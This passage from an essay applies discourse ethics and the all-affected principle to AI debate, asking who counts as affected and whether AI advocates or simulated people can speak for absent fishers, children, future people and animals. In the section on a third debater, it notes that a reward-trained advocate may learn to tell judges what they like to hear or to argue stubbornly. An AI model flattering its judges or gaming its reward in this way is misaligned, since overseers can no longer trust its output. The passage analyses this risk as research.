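People may refuse a norm that they could accept, as the hotel owner did when refusing norm C for the sake of a pool. They may also accept a norm for the wrong reasons. A tired farmer might vote for norm A because everyone else at the table has, and regret it later. So the share of people who vote for a norm doesn't measure its validity. If 70% vote in favour, the other 30% might have no good objection, or one of them might have an objection that defeats the norm.

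"Could" is also easier to abuse than "would". An official can always claim that the fishers *could* accept norm A if they were more public-spirited, and no survey can refute a claim about what people might agree to under ideal conditions. But if informed fishers on the panel keep refusing norm A after hearing the city's case, anyone who still says they could accept it has to explain what is wrong with their reasons.

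For (D), then, a sample's list of objections, with the reasons behind them, is more useful than its vote. The authority could pass the list to the debaters and require the system defending a norm to answer every objection. This would partly solve the earlier problem that a debater can't raise an objection it has never come across. Using a list would also reduce the harm from an unlucky draw, because fishers who were not selected could add their own objections.

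## Who counts as affected, and who can speak for those who are absent?

Fishers who miss out on a seat can add to the list of objections only if the authority counts them as affected. So far, the river example has taken as given that those affected are 102,300 living people, people not yet born and the river's animals. A real authority would have to decide who is affected, and it could decide the debate in advance by leaving out a group.

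### Drawing up the list

Deciding who is affected is itself a decision that affects people. If the authority asks only city residents whether the fishers count, the residents may say no, but asking the fishers too would already count them. The political theorist Frederick Whelan described this circularity in 1983. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, quotes Whelan's argument that democracy can't resolve it because democracy is a way for a group to make decisions, so the group has to exist first. A referendum on who may vote wouldn't help because, as *Democracy for the 21th Century* (2015) points out, somebody would have to decide who may vote in the referendum, and so on without end.

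The circularity is less of a problem for (U) than for elections, because people must be on the electoral roll to vote but can point to a loss without being on any list. If the river stops reaching the fishing grounds, the fishers have a reason to be included even if nobody has listed them. *Boundaries of Political Communities and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) takes a related approach, using the principle to choose the procedures by which communities draw their boundaries.

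It is harder to say which effects count. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether the principle covers every interest or only significant ones, and whether people must be actually, probably or merely possibly affected. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that "actually affected" can't work, because nobody knows who will be affected until the decision is made. If the fishers had a say and the authority turned the diversion down, they would lose nothing. By this test they would have had no claim to a say, even though having one may be why the diversion was rejected. Goodin concluded that the principle must include everyone whom any option could affect, including options that nobody has proposed yet, which means almost everyone in the world on almost every question. According to Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, Goodin would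 give them all a vote, through representatives.

Lagerspetz agrees that this is the only coherent reading but thinks it defeats the principle's original purpose of drawing boundaries. Habermas seems to accept an equally wide reach in his 1992 wording of (D), which refers to "all possibly affected persons". Such a reach is awkward for an election, because a billion voters with little at stake would outvote those with more. It's much less awkward for (U), because a distant shopkeeper who might pay slightly more for fish can be counted as affected without changing the result, unless the shopkeeper has a good objection.

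Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey answer the problem of numbers differently, arguing that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. Fung and Gray note that institutions already do something like this. A school's parent–teacher association, for example, admits parents and teachers but not neighbours. In the earlier example, each farmer and fisher had 60 times as much at stake as a city resident, so proportional votes would defeat norm A by 138,000 to 100,000. But if the city paid the farmers enough to win them over, the 300 fishers would have 18,000 votes against 220,000. Because proportional votes are still added together, they can't protect a small group the way (U) does. Someone also has to measure the stakes, and the hotel owner has a reason to exaggerate.

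Warren instead limits the principle to people's essential interests in self-development and self-determination, which would include a fisher's living but not the hotel pool.

A rival view gives the decision to those who must obey it. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, calls this the all-subjected principle and treats it as one of the two leading answers to the boundary problem. It has a good rationale, since a government that can fine and imprison people owes them a say that it doesn't owe to everyone it affects. But the authority can't give orders to anyone across the border, so the fishers would have no say in the decision that harms them most. The principle may explain who should elect the authority, but it is a poor guide to whose objections the authority should hear.

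### When the verdict becomes training data

A ruling on the diversion mostly affects people along one river. If developers also train a model on the ruling, they slightly change the model's advice to people on other rivers, and perhaps to an official who wants to close a village hospital for the benefit of a city. Nobody can list everyone affected at the time of the debate, because that depends on who later asks the model for advice and who follows it.

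Strictly speaking, no one is subject to the model either. A water authority on another continent might adopt a norm the model recommends, and local residents would then have to obey a rule that a stranger's verdict helped to shape. The all-subjected principle gives them a say over the water authority, but not over the model.

Giving people influence in proportion to their stake produces a more useful result here. One verdict among 200,000 changes a model very little, so hardly anyone has much at stake in it. The choice of who judges all 200,000, and under what instructions, affects a great many people. If outsiders can influence only part of the process, they should therefore influence that choice before any single verdict. Fung and Gray also describe a modest use of the all-affected principle as a tripwire that prompts an investigation. For example, developers could investigate why a model's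 recommendations keep disadvantaging one group if no member of that group has judged, advised or reviewed anything.

The debate about (U) doesn't need a complete list of affected parties, because the second debater may name any party p. But the judge still has to agree that p is affected. A city judge who doesn't consider the river beyond the border could dismiss the fishers as unaffected without considering their objection.

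### Four kinds of absence

People outside the sampled population, such as the fishers, need to be invited more than they need an advocate. The people on other rivers whom a trained model will later affect are also alive and able to speak, but nobody can invite them because nobody yet knows who they are. An advocate can raise the kinds of objection they might have, and developers can give them a way to complain once the model's advice reaches them.

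A ten-year-old from the fishing village can say a good deal about leaving it, but an infant can't. Parents usually speak for their children, but a parent who wants the compensation money now may not be the best judge of what the child will want at 30. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), Habermas argued that parents could alter an embryo's genes only to prevent an extreme harm, because they could presume the later person's consent to that but not to a talent they had chosen. By the same reasoning, an advocate may assume that a child will want safe drinking water, but not that a fisher's child will want to fish.

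In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö argues that nobody can affect people who will live several generations from now, so a democracy can leave them out without violating the principle. The best-known reason for thinking so is Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. A large river diversion, for example, would change where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. After a few generations, the people living by the ruined river would be different individuals from those who would have lived by a healthy one. They couldn't complain that the diversion made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed.

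This argument is strong if affecting people means making them better or worse off than they would otherwise have been. But (U) is a test of whether people could accept a norm's effects on their interests, and whoever lives there in 2150 will have an interest in water. They could reasonably say that their interests were ignored in a norm that left them without water, even if they owed their existence to that norm.

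A 2015 Welsh law created a Future Generations Commissioner to speak for people who don't yet exist. The Commissioner advises public bodies, reviews how they consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and makes recommendations. A public body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way of dealing with the matter, and it must publish its response. The Commissioner can't block a decision. Sophie Howe, the first Commissioner, opposed a new motorway near Newport. The Welsh government abandoned the road in 2019, citing its cost and environmental effects, so it's hard to say how much Howe's opposition contributed. The duty to publish a response may be the part most worth copying, because a water authority that had to answer an advocate in writing couldn't quietly ignore the objection.

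Animals are the hardest case for Habermas, because his theory rests on agreement between speakers. In *Justification and Application*, he argued that people nevertheless have duties to animals that resemble moral duties, because people live with animals and communicate with them in a limited way, rather than only observing them. In these dealings an animal can be hurt and needs protection. But Habermas thought these duties had limits, and that the case for preserving plants and whole species rested on ethical and aesthetic reasons, not on duties of this kind.

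On this account, a farmer's dog has a stronger claim than a trout that no one has ever met. That seems arbitrary, because if the trout can suffer, it suffers in warm, shallow water whether or not it has ever dealt with people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that "all affected" might include every moral patient, meaning any being to whom people can owe something. An advocate could then speak for the trout by explaining what the diversion would do to it and why that should matter, but couldn't report what the trout would accept.

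### Who appointed the advocate?

Politicians get their authority to represent people from voters, and lawyers get theirs from clients. An AI advocate for the fishers gets its authority only from the developer or official who wrote its instructions. The political theorist Michael Saward defines representation more broadly, as a claim that someone makes to an audience. The singer Bono made such a claim when he said that he represented Africans who had never asked him to. Saward argues that the legitimacy of a claim like this depends largely on whether the people it concerns come to accept it, which requires that they know about it and are free to reject it.

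The fishers could correct an advocate who misstated their views. On the deliberation platform *Habermolt*, each user's agent learns the user's views in an interview, and the user can inspect and correct what it produces at any time. The fishers' advocate could work under the same rule, so that any fisher who read the transcript could replace an objection that wasn't theirs. Infants, future people and trout can't correct their advocates, and the nearest substitute is a rival advocate. For instance, an ecologist and an animal welfare group might disagree about whether to protect the river's animals by killing an invasive fish, and the judge would at least learn that "the animals' view" depends on who is giving it.

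*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) distinguishes AI delegates, which reproduce what people would say, from AI trustees, which act in people's best interests, even against their present preferences. An advocate for the fishers should normally be a delegate, but an advocate for infants has to be a trustee and so has much more freedom to get their interests wrong. Trustees for people who can speak have a bad record. In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) note that caretakers and relatives often spoke for autistic people and pressed for medical treatment, while autistic people's own preference for accommodation and less stigma went unheard.

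### A third debater

AI debate could include a third system assigned to argue for an absent party, such as the fishers. But the models in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* did worse when they defended a position they didn't hold, so a model that itself favoured the diversion might argue weakly against it.

How to reward the advocate is a bigger problem. If it wins when the judge prefers its answer, training will teach it to say what city judges like to hear about fishers. If it wins whenever its objection survives, training will never reward it for admitting that an answer is good enough. Real fishers could instead grade how well it presented their case, while the judge ruled separately on whether the other side had answered it. The advocate's reward would then depend on the people it speaks for, but this would require finding fishers for many debates, and no one could give such grades for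 future people or animals.

Even a loyal advocate may have too much or too little influence for reasons unrelated to its case. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 5,947 discussions in which AI agents, each representing a simulated person, divided a budget between four priorities in AI safety. Agents moved the final budget closer to their own person's wishes when they were instructed to write more or cooperate less, and when they spoke later. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those built on Mistral Large the least. Stating preferences as numbers also helped, though exaggerated numbers helped less than accurate ones. A developer could fix the length of each speech, rotate the speaking order and use the same model for every debater, but it would be harder to stop advocates from learning to be stubborn.

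The same researchers then had 746 people try three arrangements. People preferred speaking for themselves to having an agent speak for them, and preferred an agent to giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. Using agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. So an advocate may be an acceptable second choice for people who could have taken part themselves. But these people had each given their agent an interview and could compare the result with what they wanted.

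In the closest trial of an advocate for absent people, *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) tested a tool at a three-day assembly of 19 students on making their campus more sustainable. The tool transcribed the students' discussion, picked three kinds of people they had overlooked, and wrote for each a biography, some disagreements with the discussion and a question for a panel of experts. An invented small-business owner complained that the students had ignored what their plans would cost local firms. Two groups of students then added questions about small businesses to their lists for the experts.

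The students strongly agreed that the tool had started discussions about missing perspectives, though they found some of its questions too general. Their empathy for people who disagreed with them rose during the assembly, but the researchers don't attribute this to the tool because the students had also spent the day in other discussions. One student worried that the tool might be "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". The worry seems justified, since the missing people included university staff, who presumably worked nearby.

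*KITA AI* (2026) takes the idea further for public policy. The system lists stakeholders, has AI agents debate and state their disagreements explicitly, and reports the possible outcomes of each position under several value systems. This suits the river case better than a single verdict, though the list of stakeholders raises Whelan's problem again.

### Simulated people

The other design replaces the advocate with a model that simulates the affected person's answer to the question "could you accept this norm?" If such models were accurate, developers could consult 300 simulated fishers in every debate.

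Accuracy depends on what the model knows about the person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, whose current version uses Claude Opus 5.5, simulated 1,052 Americans and compared the simulations' survey answers with the real ones:

| Basis of the prediction | Matched the person's own answer |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
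| Demographic facts, such as age and race | 60.4% |
| A two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting people's answers from their demographic group alone was barely better than giving everyone the most popular answer. Adding the interview closed about half of the remaining gap, and most of that gain remained when the researchers removed 80% of the transcript. If these rates held for the fishers, a simulation with interviews and surveys would get about 82 of the 300 fishers wrong on a typical question, while about 62 would change their own answers within two weeks. That isn't bad, but richer information didn't help predict what people did in games with real money, where they decided how much to keep, share or entrust to others. People deciding on a drought norm must also consider what they would give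 up for others.

Interviews also work only for people who can give them. If developers can interview a fisher for half an hour, they can ask about the drought norm in the same conversation. They have at best the demographic version for future people and anyone else they can't reach.

When a language model speaks for a group, it often describes the group as outsiders imagine it. Wang and colleagues found this in 2023 when they compared four models with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. For example, when GPT-4 spoke about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border. The models also gave a narrower range of answers than the people in each group did. Wang and colleagues traced the first fault to online text, which often mentions a group without being written by its members. They traced the second to a training method that rewards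 a model for producing the most likely text, which favours a group's most typical answers over its rarer ones.

Newer models have the same problem. Park and colleagues found that demographic simulations had 70% of the spread of real people's answers, and that the simulated people's attitudes matched their political ideology too closely. Using interviews and surveys raised the spread to 87%. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested 23 open-weight models as judges of subjective matters such as offensiveness. Giving a judge a demographic profile moved its answers towards those of majority groups and away from those of minority groups. Developers who tell a model to "judge this as a fisher would" would want the opposite. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing a simulated person's entire demographic identity changed a model's answers by less than 2% of the answers' error, and the model was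 least trustworthy for racial groups.

The results for averages are better. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that needs no interviews. It predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly 84.3% of the time. On questions held back from training, its predicted distribution of answers was off by about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for assuming that every group matched the national figure.

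A simulation can match a population's averages and still leave out the people who matter most to (U). Suppose half of the fishers want to stay and would refuse money, while the other half want to leave and would take it. A simulation could get both totals right without including anyone like them, if its fishers who want to stay would take the money and those who want to leave would refuse it. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) measure this fault in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*. Using each real person's complete set of answers, they compare the distance to the nearest simulated person with the distance to the nearest other real person. A ratio of 1 means that the simulation covers people as well as another human sample would.

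On questions from the World Values Survey, six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28, where lower is better. A crude program that drew each answer separately from the human totals, ignoring how answers correlate, scored 1.16. Most of the models were small, and stronger models or more reasoning sometimes matched or beat the crude program. None did as well as a standard statistical model fitted to the human data, which scored 1.04. The score is based on the people whom the simulation covers worst, who are the most likely to have an objection that nobody expected.

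Simulated people also have to change their minds as real people would, since (U) concerns what people could accept after hearing one another. In a preliminary experiment by Anthis and colleagues, simulated people were so easily satisfied with written policies that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers switched to budgets to get any lasting disagreement. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) compared groups of five AI agents with real citizens' assemblies on 12 subjects. The agents' discussions were about as respectful and well argued as the assemblies', but the agents' initial views were only about a third as diverse.

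Flechtner then gave agents value profiles drawn from real assembly members. That made them more diverse than people, but they still didn't deliberate like people. Human members moved closer mainly in which policies they preferred, while the agents moved closer in which considerations they endorsed and kept their policy preferences. This was a pilot with 60 discussions and two models, so this result may not hold generally. If it does, a simulated fisher could accept the city's need for water as a good reason and still reject the same norms as before, even where a real fisher would have given way.

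### Can a language model take part in discourse?

Some philosophers would object to both designs even if the simulations were perfect. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, argues that chatbots aren't communicative agents in Habermas's sense. They adapt to what people type, but they don't reflect on their own norms and change course because a reason has convinced them. Monti also thinks chatbots can influence how people understand their own needs by supplying the words for them. A fisher who reads an AI advocate's fluent speech about "loss of ecosystem services" may begin to describe the village in those terms and ask for what the phrase suggests.

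Crosato's (2024) preface to a journal issue on the subject, *Discourse Ethics to the Test of ICTs*, summarises two of Habermas's own reasons for doubt. The first is that people become responsible speakers by growing up among others who ask them for reasons, which machines haven't done. The second is that a participant designed by someone else can't be the equal of the rest. The second reason has some force here, because the authority that wants the water might also commission the fishers' advocate.

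The same preface describes two views that are more accommodating of machines. Paolo Capriati asks whether machines can meet two requirements of discourse, understanding others and having legitimate interests, and suggests that they can communicate, though not linguistically in the strict sense. Monti's earlier essay calls AI writers a special kind of co-participant. They aren't equal to human speakers, but they contribute to a shared conversation when people take up what they write and take responsibility for it.

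That earlier view supplies a good reply to the objection, at least for advocates. People can assess an objection no matter who raises it. If a model points out that norm B would empty the village school, they can check whether that is true and ask whether it matters, as they could if the point came from an anonymous letter. But when a simulated fisher accepts norm C, no real person has accepted it, and the answer is only as good as the prediction behind it. Developers should therefore use simulated people to look for objections and not to certify consent. Mistakes also do less harm this way, since a spurious objection wastes some of the judge's time, while a spurious acceptance can lead to a village losing its river.

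### What advocates add on the river

Norm C gives the city a tenth of the river, compensates those who lose and guarantees a flow to the sea. The fisher on the panel accepted it. Advocates for absent parties could still find fault with it:

| Absent party | Objection to norm C | What evidence could settle | What the judge must still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children in the fishing villages | Parents may spend the compensation before we grow up | How long similar payments have lasted | Whether part of the money should go into a fund that parents can't touch |
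| People living there in 2150 | The city will pump groundwater to replace the river water it gives up, and leave us none | How fast the groundwater refills | How much the city should go short now for their sake |
| Trout upstream | The flow to the sea keeps the fishing grounds alive, but our pools dry out | Which pools dry out, and for how long | Whether the suffering of fish can count against watering parks |
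| People on smaller rivers | A tenth of our river is all that we can spare | How many rivers are like this | Whether one norm should cover them all |

The panel raised none of these objections, because nobody on it had a reason to think of them. The objections also point to amendments, such as a limit on pumping and a share that shrinks as the river does. An advocate therefore adds most when the panel has forgotten somebody.

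It adds much less in the last column. The advocate for people in 2150 can show that the groundwater takes 80 years to refill, but it can't say whether they would forgive the city for pumping some of it in an emergency. The judge could put that kind of question to the living fishers and ask whether the answer satisfied them. For people in 2150, the judge has to answer it alone, and none of them can object if the answer favours the city.

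The authority can at least keep some of these rulings open. If it records why the judge thought the children's fund was large enough and sets a date for reviewing the ruling, a child who is five during the drought can read the reasons at 18 and challenge them.
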